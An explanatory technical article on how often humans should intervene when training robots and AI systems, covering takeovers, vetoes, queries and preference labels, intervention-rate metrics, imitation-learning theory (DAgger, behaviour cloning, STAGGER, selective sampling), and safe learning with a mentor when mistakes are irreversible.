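# How the frequency of human intervention affects what AI systems learn and how safely they learn it

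## What counts as an intervention and what its frequency costs

Many AI systems learn while a person watches and can step in. An *intervention* is any act by which this overseer changes what the system does or what it learns from, such as taking over the controls, blocking an action, answering a request for help, or judging which of two outputs is better. People who train robots, driving software and language models have to choose how often to intervene, because intervening too much and intervening too little both cause problems.

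In *HiL-ResRL*, Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to fit a plug into a socket that the arm partly hides from the cameras. An operator with a hand controller can steer the arm back when it starts to wobble or drift, or declare the attempt a failure and force a reset when it jams or is about to do damage. Timing these interventions is difficult, because an operator who steps in at the first wobble never finds out whether the arm would have recovered, while one who waits may let it ram the plug into the rim. The arm tripped its automatic emergency stop 15 times in an hour of training without a human and twice in an hour with one. This is one comparison on one task, and because the operator was both steering and resetting, the comparison doesn't show how much each kind of help contributed.

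### How such a system learns

The arm's *policy* is the rule that picks its next movement based on what its cameras and sensors register. The policy is usually a neural network, and there are two main ways to train it. In *imitation learning*, it learns to copy an expert's actions. In *reinforcement learning*, it learns by trial and error from a *reward*, a number that scores what happened (for the plug, whether it went in). A reward that comes only at the end gives little guidance about any single movement, so many reinforcement learners also build a *value function*, which estimates the future reward to expect from a state or an action. Reinforcement learners also need *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results they cannot yet predict.

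In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) compare reinforcement learning with imitation, using the example of a household robot that has to load a dishwasher. Reinforcement learning would need a great many attempts and a well-defined reward. Imitation needs fewer attempts and no reward, but its small errors add up, and the robot may end up breaking the dishes.

The simplest form of imitation learning is *behaviour cloning*. Engineers record an expert's action in each of a set of states, then adjust the policy, without further help from the expert, until its actions match the recorded ones as closely as possible. When the policy runs on its own, a slightly crooked grasp puts the robot arm in a position that no recording contains. The next action is worse as a result, and the arm moves further from the recorded states. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy's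 own actions lead to is called *covariate shift*, and it is the main reason people intervene during imitation learning.

### Four ways of stepping in

In a *takeover*, the human controls the system for one or more steps. In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a system for industrial assembly, the operator's hand movements replace the policy's actions for as long as the operator holds down a button. Operators can also use a takeover to steer the robot into a rare failure so that it has to learn how to recover.

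A *veto* blocks an action or ends an attempt without showing what to do instead. The forced reset in the plug case is close to a veto. To veto single actions, a person has to see each one before it happens, which Korkmaz and Bıyık consider unrealistic for robots. In their set-up, the person decides based on a guess about what the robot will do next.

An *answered query* is an intervention that the machine initiates. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot exploring an area sends alerts to a human teammate. In offline simulations, the robot made 7.7 square metres more progress after an intervention than when it carried on alone from a closely matched situation (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0).

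A person gives a *preference label* by comparing two outputs, or two recordings of behaviour, and picking the better one, without ever taking the controls. A *reward model*, a second network trained on many such choices, then scores new outputs in the person's place. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) cites a large study on Atari video games that needed more than 5,500 labels for each policy.

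A single human intervention can serve several purposes. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes between taking control to prevent harm, supplying a correct action to learn from, judging an outcome, and approving a change. It recommends recording these roles separately, since researchers can otherwise count the same takeover as a safety measure, as training data and as evidence of autonomy.

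The forms also differ in who starts them. In *human-gated* control, the person decides when to intervene, as with the plug, and so must notice trouble. In *robot-gated* control, the learning system decides, so it must detect its own trouble. In *LazyDAgger* (2021), for example, the robot requests help, the supervisor takes over, and the system determines when it no longer needs help.

### From labelling every step to taking over

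The older remedy for covariate shift, used by the 2011 algorithm DAgger, is to let the learner act and then have an expert label each state it visited with the action it should have taken. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) shows why few people do this with real robots. A 30-second task on a robot that receives 20 commands a second has 600 states, so the expert must provide 600 labels per attempt, or 12,000 for 20 attempts. For each label, the expert has to estimate the right movement for an arm with six degrees of freedom without moving the arm, and people get many of these estimates wrong.

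A takeover yields the same kind of data with much less work. If the operator controls the arm for five of the 30 seconds, the system records 100 expert actions as the operator performs them. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) describes a second advantage: people take over near risky moments of contact, so the labels are concentrated where errors would otherwise compound. The operator still has to watch the other 25 seconds. The learner gets no correct actions for those seconds, only a hint that its own were acceptable because the operator didn't intervene.

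How much a policy gains from human takeovers depends on how the data is used in training. Mandlekar and colleagues had an operator supervise a simulated arm threading a rod through a ring. Training on complete demonstrations gave a 76.7% success rate. Training on about the same number of human actions from takeovers, with the robot's own steps discarded, gave 75.3%. When they kept the robot's steps and drew half of every training batch from the takeovers, the same recordings gave 87.3%. The designer therefore sets how much influence the human has on the policy separately from the share of time the human spends in control.

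### What "how often" can mean

The *intervention rate* is the share of steps that a human controls. If a human controls 120 of an attempt's 600 steps, the rate is 20%. Those 120 steps could be one six-second takeover or twelve takeovers of half a second each. The rate is the same, but in the second case the operator has to take control and hand it back twelve times. *LazyDAgger* counts these switches as part of the supervisor's burden, and *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) lets the user set a budget for them before training starts.

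The number of interventions and the total human time they take can move in opposite directions. *AURA* (2026), which describes a system for shared control in city navigation, used simulations to compared takeovers lasting a fifth of a second with takeovers lasting one, two or three seconds. Longer takeovers increased total human time but reduced the number of takeovers, because one long takeover covers several moments that would each have triggered a short one.

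In other cases all the measures fall together. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, had operators correct robots on eight tasks over four rounds, retraining the policy after each. Takeovers per attempt fell by 63.4%, the share of steps under human control by 69.5% and the time under human control by 72.0%. Time fell more than the number of takeovers, so the average takeover must also have become roughly a quarter shorter.

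Even the plain intervention rate has more than one definition. *Easy-IIL* (2026) divides all human actions in a dataset by all actions. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) calculates the share within each attempt, then averages over attempts, and it counts stopping or asking for help as intervention. If a short attempt has 50 human steps out of 100 and a long one has 90 out of 900, the first method gives 14% and the second gives 30%.

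A *schedule* is a rule for how the frequency, timing and length of interventions change during training. Ai and colleagues compared two schedules in simulation, each with 100 corrected attempts. One used a single batch of 100, and the other used four batches of 25 with retraining in between. The four-batch schedule ended 3.6 percentage points higher on one task and 10.0 points higher on the other. The second gap is weak evidence, since the single-batch results on that task varied by about 15 points between evaluation runs. Mandlekar and colleagues made a similar comparison and found no significant difference on threading and a difference of about 7% on a longer coffee-making task.

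The last quantity is the *label budget*, the total number of expert actions or human judgements allowed over the whole of training. *Sample efficiency* is how much performance a method gains per unit of a given resource. The choice of resource matters because a method that needs few human labels can still need many robot hours.

### Costs on both sides

Frequent intervention takes more human time than the intervention rate shows. Ai and colleagues note that they measured only active takeovers, although their operators supervised throughout. Time alone doesn't capture the effort involved, so the *Easy-IIL* experiments also used a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and frustration. Some of the time is wasted, which *AutoIntervene* (2026) attributes partly to how operators hand back control. They rely on judgement and a button, so a takeover can continue into states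 that the policy already handles.

Frequent intervention can also impair the robot's learning. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of interventions had a large effect on training, particularly for two existing methods, one of them HIL-SERL, a system for training real robots with human corrections. In some uncertain states, letting the robot explore alone within safety limits often worked better than frequent guidance. The researchers' protocol for their operator included leaving the robot alone after a severe deviation, stepping in early once such deviations kept recurring, and giving a full demonstration after five failed attempts in a row. They concede that nobody can follow it strictly in practice. Frequent help can also make the policy dependent on it. If the operator always steps in before the hard part of a task, the policy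 gets little practice at that part, and the people training it learn little about what it can do alone.

Rare or late intervention also has drawbacks. Zhu and colleagues describe a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If a person takes over just before impact, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path, in which case it will need rescuing again. In their experiments, learning from delayed interventions was less effective overall than learning from prompt ones.

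Uncorrected errors also waste experience. *UniIntervene* (2026) suggests that the main problem in training real robots with a human in the loop is slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure. That seems plausible for robot arms, where an operator can usually reset the scene and try again, but it would be a poor guide for a car in traffic. A *catastrophe* here is a mistake that cannot be undone, as distinct from one that only lowers the average score. Where catastrophes are possible, the harm from one missed intervention can outweigh any human time saved.

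### Success with help and success without it

A robot that finishes its task with a person's help has not shown that it can finish alone. Suppose an operator supervises 100 attempts and steps in on 40, all of which then succeed. Of the other 60, 55 succeed. The success rate with supervision is 95%, but the *unaided success rate*, the share of attempts the system completes with no human help, could be anywhere from 55% to 95%, because nobody knows how many of the 40 would have succeeded without the operator. Measuring it requires a separate test in which nobody steps in.

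Ai and colleagues ran such tests. They counted the supervised attempts that finished without a takeover, and they also tested the final policies alone, which succeeded 93.9% of the time on average, up from 25.6% before any corrections. In *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) generally recommend reporting assisted successes and resets separately and stating the denominator of the intervention rate. They write that leaving out the human effort overstates autonomy. They also warn about small tests. Tests of 20 or 25 attempts are common with real robots, but at a true success rate of 50%, a test of 20 attempts has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

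### Why an intervention rate falls

Developers often present a falling intervention rate as evidence that a system is learning. Korkmaz and Bıyık offer a model of the human that shows why this is not enough. The probability that a person steps in is

Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c),

where Q(s, a) is the value of what the person would do in state s, E[Q(s, a′)] is the value the person expects from the robot's action, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the result into a probability. As the robot improves, and the person notices, the gap between the two values closes and interventions become rarer. But they also become rarer if c goes up, say because the controller is awkward, and then the robot may have learned nothing. When ten people supervised a real robot arm with no instructions on how often to step in, they did so at a rate of about 30–40%.

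The overseer can also change. Zhu and colleagues model a person who adds up the robot's errors over a recent window and steps in when the sum passes a threshold. Suppose the policy makes an error of 0.1 at every step and the window spans 31 steps. With a threshold of 1, the person intervenes after 11 steps, and with a threshold of 2, after 21. Raising the threshold to 3.5 reduces the intervention rate to zero without improving the policy, because the sum cannot exceed 3.1.

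Distraction and trust both raise the threshold for intervening. While collecting their data, Zhu and colleagues saw experts fail to react in time, or wait to see whether the vehicle would recover and then take over too late to prevent a crash. Fatigue may also make overseers less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human accuracy as declining with accumulated work after a warm-up phase, though this is an assumption taken from psychology, not a measurement of overseers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who rarely need to intervene lose track of what the system is doing and therefore lose the ability to intervene well. Operators also differ from the start in how much they intervene. In a small study by Ai and colleagues, three operators each trained a robot to hang a mug, and in the first round one of them controlled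 it for 34.6% of the time, compared with about 16% for the other two.

A falling intervention rate can also mean that the rule for intervening has changed. Over two rounds of retraining, the intervention rate of *ARMADA* (2025), a system that detects its own failures and calls for help, fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, an earlier system. But ARMADA had further to fall, because its procedure for rewinding failed attempts required more human involvement in the first round. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to intervene and can hand control to other programs, while the human keeps an override. Human-controlled steps can then decline just because a program is stepping in instead. To account for this, the evaluation tracks how much of the time each controller was in charge and measures success separately after training.

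Human effort can also shift to work that the intervention rate doesn't count. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that takeovers may become rarer while people spend more time on demonstrations, outcome labels, audits and approvals, so that total oversight increases despite the lower intervention rate.

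## How many expert labels a learner needs, in theory

In real systems, the intervention rate depends on the overseer's patience, trust and tools as well as on the learner. Theorists of imitation learning instead assume an expert who answers every question, and calculate how many answers, or labels, a learner needs before its policy scores nearly as well as the expert's. Their results are mostly bounds on how far the learner's score can still fall below the expert's after a given number of labels. The case for frequent questions has looked stronger or weaker over the years, largely because researchers have changed what they count as one unit of the expert's work.

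### How small errors compound

Suppose a task lasts H steps, and a policy trained by behaviour cloning departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the states the expert visits. If each mistake affected only one step, the policy would make about Hε mistakes per attempt. But because of covariate shift, one mistake can lead to more until the attempt ends, so an error at step 10 of 100 can spoil the other 90. The total over all the steps at which the first error might happen grows with the square of H. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the bound as H²ε and points to problems where the loss does grow that fast. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, Hε is 0.1 mistakes per attempt and H²ε is 10.

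The damage from a mistake depends on how easily the expert can correct it. Let μ be the most future reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When a car drifts slightly within its lane, μ is small because a good driver can steer back and lose little reward. Ross and colleagues show that a policy with error rate ε in the states *it visits itself* loses at most μHε. If μ is a small constant, this bound grows with H instead of H². If one wrong action can lose all later reward, μ can be as large as H, and the bound grows with H² again.

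### DAgger and its mixing schedule

To get a low error rate in the learner's own states, someone has to label those states. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", does this in rounds. In round i:

1. The expert and the learner perform the task together. At each step the expert's action goes to the controls with probability β_i, and otherwise the learner's does.
2. The expert labels every visited state with the right action, whoever was in control.
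3. The new labels join all the labels from earlier rounds.
4. Training on the whole collection produces the policy for the next round.

Usually β is 1 in the first round, so that the expert acts alone and nobody has to supply an initial policy. After the last round, the engineers keep the policy that does best in validation.

The mixing parameter β_i is the intervention rate for round i. It affects which states the expert labels but not how many, because the expert labels every state the system visits. Lowering β shifts the labels from states near the expert's usual path toward states the learner reaches through its own mistakes.

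The guarantee holds only if the average of β_i over all rounds tends to zero. At least one of the policies then loses at most μHε plus a constant, provided the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to μH. Here ε is the error of the one policy that best fits the labels from all rounds. The guarantee is therefore conditional, as the survey *Physical AI* notes, because the bound is useful only if some policy can fit the expert's choices in the labeled states. The bound also assumes unlimited attempts in each round. With a fixed number of attempts per round, the version Ross and colleagues prove needs a number of rounds proportional to (μH)², though they expect a finer analysis could improve on this.

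"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" compared schedules for how often the expert, rather than the learner, controlled the game in Super Mario Bros. The expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. Each schedule ran for 20 rounds with 5,000 labels per round, and the score was the average distance Mario travelled in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. In one schedule the expert controlled the game only in round 1. In nine others its share of control was multiplied by a constant p each round, with p ranging from 0.1 to 0.9.

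| Schedule | Expert's share of steps in round 5 | Average share over 20 rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert acts in round 1 only | 0% | 5% | 2,980 |
| p = 0.5 | 6% | 10% | 3,030 |
| p = 0.9 | 66% | 44% | Clearly slower, still improving after round 20 |

Mario's typical failure explains the pattern. The expert jumps well before it reaches an obstacle, so its recordings never include Mario pressed up against one, and a cloned policy gets stuck there. Letting the learner act produces labels for that situation. If the learner always acts, though, many of the early labels come from the same stuck position, and an occasional expert action frees Mario to reach other states. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is why p = 0.5 did best. Its lead is under 2%, and it was the best of nine values they tried, so the result is weak evidence for that schedule. The slow progress with p =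 0.9 is better evidence against leaving the expert in control for long.

A second test used a human expert, who labelled steering for a racing game on a track with no barriers. The expert drove only the first of 20 laps and labelled about 1,000 states per lap. After five laps of training the policy almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. More laps driven by the expert did not improve a cloned policy, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries to learn from.

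Random mixing works better when the expert is a planning program than when it is a person. On a robot that receives 20 commands a second, β = 0.5 would switch control about ten times a second. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching makes the system oscillate, which makes it hard for experts to give corrections. In HG-DAgger, a human-gated variant, the expert takes over when the state looks unsafe and hands back control afterwards. For human experts, the β schedules therefore suggest only loosely that takeovers should become rare fairly early.

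### When whole demonstrations are enough

The contrast between H² and H was for years the main theoretical argument for interactive learning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of this contrast came from how theorists had analysed behaviour cloning. They studied cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which is log(1/p) when the policy gives probability p to the expert's action. Engineers already use this loss widely, including for language models.

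Let R be the largest total reward that one attempt can earn, B the number of candidate policies the learner chooses among, and n the number of complete expert demonstrations. Leaving out constant factors, the gap between the expert's expected reward and the learner's is then at most

R · log B / n.

The length of the task does not appear. The older analysis gave RH · log B / n.

The proof treats each attempt as a whole. The learner and the expert behave identically until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in an attempt is the same whichever of them is acting. An attempt without any disagreement gets the same reward the expert would have gotten, and an attempt with one loses at most R. The gap in expected reward is therefore at most R times the chance of any disagreement, and training with the logarithmic loss shrinks that chance in proportion to log B / n, however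 long the attempt is. A single mistake may still ruin the rest of the attempt, but the analysis counts that loss only once.

An interactive learner cannot, in general, do better than cloning with the same number of fully labelled attempts. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies where every learner, interactive or not, has a gap of at least order H/n. This holds even with μ = 1, where a wrong action loses no more than one step's reward. For n labelled attempts, DAgger's bound is μH · log B / n. If every step can earn up to one point, then R = H, and DAgger's bound is lower than cloning's only when μ is below 1.

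Their experiments fit the theory. When they lengthened a simulated walking task and the Atari game BeamRider while holding the total reward fixed, the cloned policies fell no further behind their experts. The gap did grow with length in a text task that involved closing nested brackets in the right order. The researchers attributed this to the expert's policy, which has to be more complex for longer sequences, and that means a larger B in the formula.

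The result has limits. It applies to policies that share parameters across all the steps of a task, as nearly all practical policies do. With a separate policy for each step, DAgger can still do better. Interaction can also help for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. In one two-step task the researchers constructed, the expert's first move follows a very complicated pattern, but a simple second move corrects any first move. A learner with only recordings must learn the pattern, whereas DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction from a handful of attempts. In another task, the expert never enters a state that would reveal which of two policies it follows. A learner that deliberately enters that state solves the task almost at once, but DAgger gains nothing because it doesn't seek out informative states. The researchers call these examples somewhat contrived, and nobody has shown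 how often real tasks resemble them.

### Paying per label

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, accept the negative result but count individual labels instead of fully labelled attempts. They observe that in the two-state problem each state leads only back to itself, so one label is as informative as all H labels for an attempt. An interactive learner would therefore do better to request one label and start a new attempt than to request all H.

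Their algorithm STAGGER does this. It runs the current policy for a full attempt, picks one visited state at random, obtains the expert's action for that state alone, updates the policy and starts again. After N labels it has produced N policies, and the final system picks one of them at random at the start of each attempt. Its gap to the expert is at most of order

μH · log B / N.

Comparing this with behaviour cloning requires a price. Let a recorded state with its expert action cost one unit and an interactive label cost C units. Li and Zhang take C to be at least 1, because judging a state the learner has wandered into is usually harder than recording the next step of a demonstration. N interactive labels then cost CN units. The same money buys CN recorded steps, or CN/H demonstrations. Putting n = CN/H into the bound for cloning gives

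RH · log B / (C · N).

The ratio of STAGGER's bound to this one is μC/R, because H, log B and N cancel. Interaction therefore has the better guarantee when C is below R/μ. Li and Zhang state the condition as C much smaller than R/μ, since both formulas leave out constant factors.

Suppose a task is worth at most R = 100 points, an expert loses at most μ = 5 points recovering from a wrong action, and an interactive label costs twice as much as a recorded one, so C = 2. Then μC/R = 5 × 2/100 = 0.1, so STAGGER's bound is a tenth of cloning's. The two methods would break even at C = 100/5 = 20. If we also assume H = 100, log B = 10 and N = 1,000, STAGGER's bound is 5 points. The same budget of 2,000 units pays for 20 demonstrations, which give cloning a bound of 50 points, half the maximum reward. If μ were 50 instead of 5, the methods would break even at C = 2, and STAGGER would have no advantage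 in this example.

These comparisons are between two worst-case guarantees, and actual errors may be much smaller than either. The minimum number of labels any method needs, counted per state, is still an open question in general. The formula also leaves out the learner's own running time. At one label per attempt, collecting a thousand labels on a 30-second robot task takes more than eight hours of operation. C may also be high on such a robot, because people are bad at estimating arm movements without making them. A takeover probably takes less effort than labelling the same states one by one, as Li and Zhang acknowledge, but they leave accounting for the effort of takeovers to future work.

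The experiments tested STAGGER on four bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with attempts of 1,000 steps and trained neural networks as experts. When both kinds of label counted equally (C = 1), STAGGER often needed far fewer labels than cloning to reach a given score, and on several tasks it matched or beat cloning with half the labels. The gains were largest for the harder bodies, a running "cheetah" and a two-legged walker, and smaller for a four-legged "ant" and a one-legged hopper.

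TRAGGER, a variant that has the expert label every state of each attempt, needed many more labels than STAGGER on the ant and the cheetah, and in many cases did worse than plain cloning. Early policies are poor and spend most of an attempt in uninformative states, all of which the expert has to label. The difference was smaller for the hopper and the walker, where a fall ends the attempt and so limits the number of uninformative states. In these simulations, a fixed number of labels helped more when the researchers spread them thinly over many attempts, but this approach makes sense only when attempts are easy to run. Li and Zhang suggest a compromise of perhaps 50 labels per attempt, which had given comparable results in their earlier work.

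### Demonstrations first, questions later

STAGGER starts without any demonstrations, so its first labels are for states that a competent policy would rarely visit. Li and Zhang therefore also propose WARM-STAGGER, a hybrid that first uses recorded demonstrations to rule out every candidate policy that contradicts them, then runs STAGGER on the rest. Its guarantee is not much worse than the better of the guarantees for demonstrations alone and STAGGER alone, though the demonstration part may have a larger complexity term than log B.

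An invented example shows how the hybrid can beat both cloning and STAGGER. An agent walks along a cliff edge, where any wrong action sends it over permanently. Occasionally it drifts onto a safe slope, where a wrong action leads to a resting place. The agent stays there for the rest of the attempt unless it knows the way out. The expert never makes the wrong move on the slope, so no demonstration includes the resting place, and a cloned policy can avoid getting trapped only by learning the right action almost everywhere on the slope. STAGGER could learn the way out from one label, but its early policies keep falling off the edge before they reach the resting place. The hybrid learns from demonstrations how to walk along the edge, so it can reach the resting place and ask the expert for that label.

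In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, the hybrid needed far fewer labels than either method alone when it started with 800 recorded steps. With only 200 recorded steps, it still had to learn how to act in many of the edge states by falling. A simulated fall only lowers the learner's reward, so the number of questions a learner needs has to be worked out differently when falls are real and cannot be undone.

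On the MuJoCo bodies, Li and Zhang used an eighth, a quarter or a half of the label budget for demonstrations. At C = 1, the hybrid did about as well as STAGGER, and better on the ant. At C = 2, a hybrid with a suitable share of demonstrations was more cost-efficient than either pure method on all four bodies. They found this share by trying several, which someone with only one label budget cannot do.

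### Asking only when the answer could matter

STAGGER chooses its states at random, so it often requests labels that match what the policy would have done anyway. In *selective sampling*, the learner decides at each state whether to request a label. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule with guarantees for making this decision.

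Their learner keeps a model of the expert that assigns a probability to each action. The *margin* is the probability of the likeliest action minus that of the runner-up. The learner also computes how far the predictions for the current state could differ between its model and any other model that still fits the expert's past answers closely enough. It queries the expert only when the margin is small compared with this spread. Suppose the model gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, a margin of 0.4. If the models that still fit could shift the margin by 0.5, some of them might rank the other action first, so the learner asks. If they could shift it by only 0.1, they all rank the same action first, so the learner doesn't ask, because the answer would not change what it does.

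With B candidate models, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of queries is at most

L(m) + D · log B / m²

for any margin m one cares to choose. L(m) counts the steps at which the expert's own margin is below m, so that even a perfect model of the expert would be unsure. D is the *eluder dimension*, which measures how long a model class can keep producing surprises. It is roughly the length of the longest sequence of states in which, each time, some model has matched the truth closely on all the earlier states and is still clearly wrong about the next. For a linear model with d features, D is about d. For an arbitrary list of B models it can be nearly as large as B.

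If the expert's margin is never below 0.2, and D and log B are both 10, the bound is 10 × 10/0.04 = 2,500 queries. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound doesn't grow with the number of steps, so the query rate is 25% over 10,000 steps and 0.25% over a million. The query rule produces this decline automatically, whereas DAgger's falling schedule had to be set by hand. If the expert is less sure and the margin is half as large, the bound quadruples.

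Some dependence on a quantity like D is unavoidable. Sekhari and colleagues describe a model class for which any learner that makes fewer than about 100 queries in 10,000 steps must, on at least one problem, make about 100 more mistakes than the expert.

For imitation learning, they prove a version in which L(m) counts only unclear states on the path the expert would follow without noise. For example, a driver may be unsure what to do in a ditch, but this doesn't add to L(m) if good driving never leads there. On Cartpole, a standard test in which the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, their algorithm performed as well as methods that query at every step, with significantly fewer queries.

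For a large neural network, nobody can check every model that still fits the data, so practical systems use proxies for how widely those models differ. The method in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025), for example, measures how far a state is from those the expert has already labelled, and saves its questions until the attempt is over.

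### Experts who slip, and experts who know more

The main bounds for STAGGER and behaviour cloning assume a *deterministic* expert, one who always chooses the same action in the same state. They also assume *realizability*, meaning one of the learner's candidate policies is exactly the expert's. Human overseers usually violate both assumptions.

When an expert is inconsistent, the number of demonstrations a learner needs depends on what it is supposed to match. Foster and colleagues let the expert choose at random among actions and ask the learner to score as well as that expert. The gap between their scores then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations, and interaction still brings no general advantage. Sekhari and colleagues treat the randomness as error and ask the learner to match what the expert would do without it. Learning from recordings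 alone can then take a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with H. If an expert slips on 10% of steps, only about one 50-step demonstration in 200 is free of slips, and only about one 100-step demonstration in 38,000. An interactive learner can instead ask the expert again in the states that matter. Robot operators are closer to this second case, since a robot should not copy an operator's accidental hand movements.

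*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) confirms that the data needed to learn from noisy recordings can grow exponentially with H. It also shows that labelling the learner's own attempts can remove the dependence on H entirely if the noise satisfies a certain condition, and that no method can do so otherwise. The proposed algorithm achieves this but needs more data when the policy class is large. The researchers use the result to explain why on-policy distillation, in which a teacher language model corrects text that the student model has written, often works better than training the student on the teacher's own text. The theory for noise-free experts does not predict this advantage.

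Realizability fails whenever the expert acts on something the learner cannot represent. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) gives the example of a human driver who understands hand gestures at an intersection when the car's policy does not. Some error then remains no matter how many labels the learner receives, and the length of the task can matter again. Foster and colleagues find that this leftover error's contribution to the gap can grow in proportion to RH under one common measure of the error, but grows only with R under a stricter one. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Rohatgi and colleagues in which compounding errors also reappear when the learner cannot represent the expert.

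Some experiments support asking more questions when the expert sees more than the learner. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) reports tests in which optimisation programs played the expert. DAgger lowered average costs with every expert, but the gains were substantial mainly with the one that had full information about the problem. The gains with the others were marginal, and training time more than doubled for one of them. Extra rounds also brought diminishing returns, probably because the labels already covered most of the states that mattered. An overseer who sees more than the learner is therefore a better reason for interactive labelling than a long task, at least on this evidence from one kind of problem.

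Li and Zhang's theorems also cover only a finite set of actions. Their most encouraging experiments use simulated bodies that move continuously, so the theorems don't apply to them. In all of this work on imitation, more labels bring the policy closer to the expert's performance but can't take it further, because they contain no information about whether a different action would have earned more.

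## Rare supervision when mistakes cannot be undone

The bounds for DAgger, behaviour cloning and STAGGER limit lost reward, and they assume that a learner can try again after a bad attempt. A system that drives a real car or operates on a real patient cannot start over. Its supervisors need to know the chance that it finishes the whole job without a catastrophe, which can be low even when the average loss per step is small.

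### Average loss and total risk

Theorists often judge a learner by its *regret*, the gap between the reward it collects and the reward a reference policy would have collected. They usually want regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, so that the average regret per step tends to zero. A learner can achieve this by trying everything, because many good steps afterward bring down the average regret from its early mistakes.

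Survival doesn't average out like this, because the chance of surviving T steps is the product of the chances of surviving each one. If every step is 99.9% safe, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Raising that to 99% requires cutting the risk per step to about 1 in 100,000.

A risk per step that tends to zero isn't enough to make survival likely either. Suppose the average risk per step is 1/√T for a deployment of T steps. Over 100 steps, the risk per step is 10% and the chance of survival is about 0.003%. Over 10,000 steps, the risk per step is only 1%, but the chance of survival falls to about 1 in 10⁴⁴. For survival to become nearly certain, the risk per step has to shrink faster than 1/T.

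Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that most guarantees for learning by trial and error assume that no action has irreversible effects or that someone periodically resets the learner. Kosoy argues in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that algorithms with such guarantees, if they are meant for a wide enough range of environments, eventually enter every *trap* they encounter, where a trap is a state that permanently ruins the learner's prospects.

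No learner can solve the problem by experiment alone. If one untried action leads to permanently high reward and another to permanently low reward, the learner cannot tell which is which without trying one, and it cannot undo that choice. Someone who already knows which action is better can tell the learner in a single reply.

### A mentor and a rule for similar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell add such a person, the *mentor*, to the learning problem. At each step the agent observes an input x, a list of n numbers describing its situation. It then either chooses an action itself or queries the mentor, who chooses the action instead. A query is therefore a robot-gated takeover lasting one step.

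The payoff μ(x, y) is the chance that action y avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of surviving the whole run. The agent never sees a payoff, because in practice people observe whether an accident happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Regret here is the mentor's chance of surviving the run minus the agent's. The goal is for both regret and the share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor to tend to zero as T grows.

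The agent also needs some way to reuse old answers. The researchers assume *local generalization*:

|μ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here πᵐ(x) and πᵐ(x′) are the mentor's actions in the current situation x and another situation x′, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations, and L is a constant. If L is 0.5 and the distance is 0.01, copying the mentor's action from x′ adds at most half a percentage point of risk at that step.

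Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without it, any departure from the mentor's action could make catastrophe certain, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. The researchers prove that an agent that rarely queries the mentor cannot do this in general, even when the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

### Why rare questions can fail

Local generalization limits how bad each mistake can be, but not how many mistakes the agent makes. The paper's negative theorem relies on this. For any algorithm whose query rate tends to zero, there are environments in which its regret tends to 1, the worst possible value. In these environments, the mentor is perfectly safe, but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the agent knows L and the entire sequence of inputs in advance.

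The proof uses inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. It divides this range into f equal sections, and a coin flip for each section decides which of two actions is safe there. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where it carries a risk of L/(2f). An answer in one section gives no information about any other, so the agent can only guess in sections without a query. More sections mean more guessing but a smaller risk per wrong guess. The proof therefore lets f grow faster than the number of queries but more slowly than T.

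Suppose L = 1 and the agent makes T^(2/3) queries. In a million steps it makes 10,000 queries, and the proof uses 100,000 sections. At least 90% of the sections never get a query, so the agent errs on about 450,000 steps. Each error carries an average risk of 1 in 400,000, which leaves the agent with about a 32% chance of survival. Over 10¹² steps the query rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance of survival falls to about 4 in a million.

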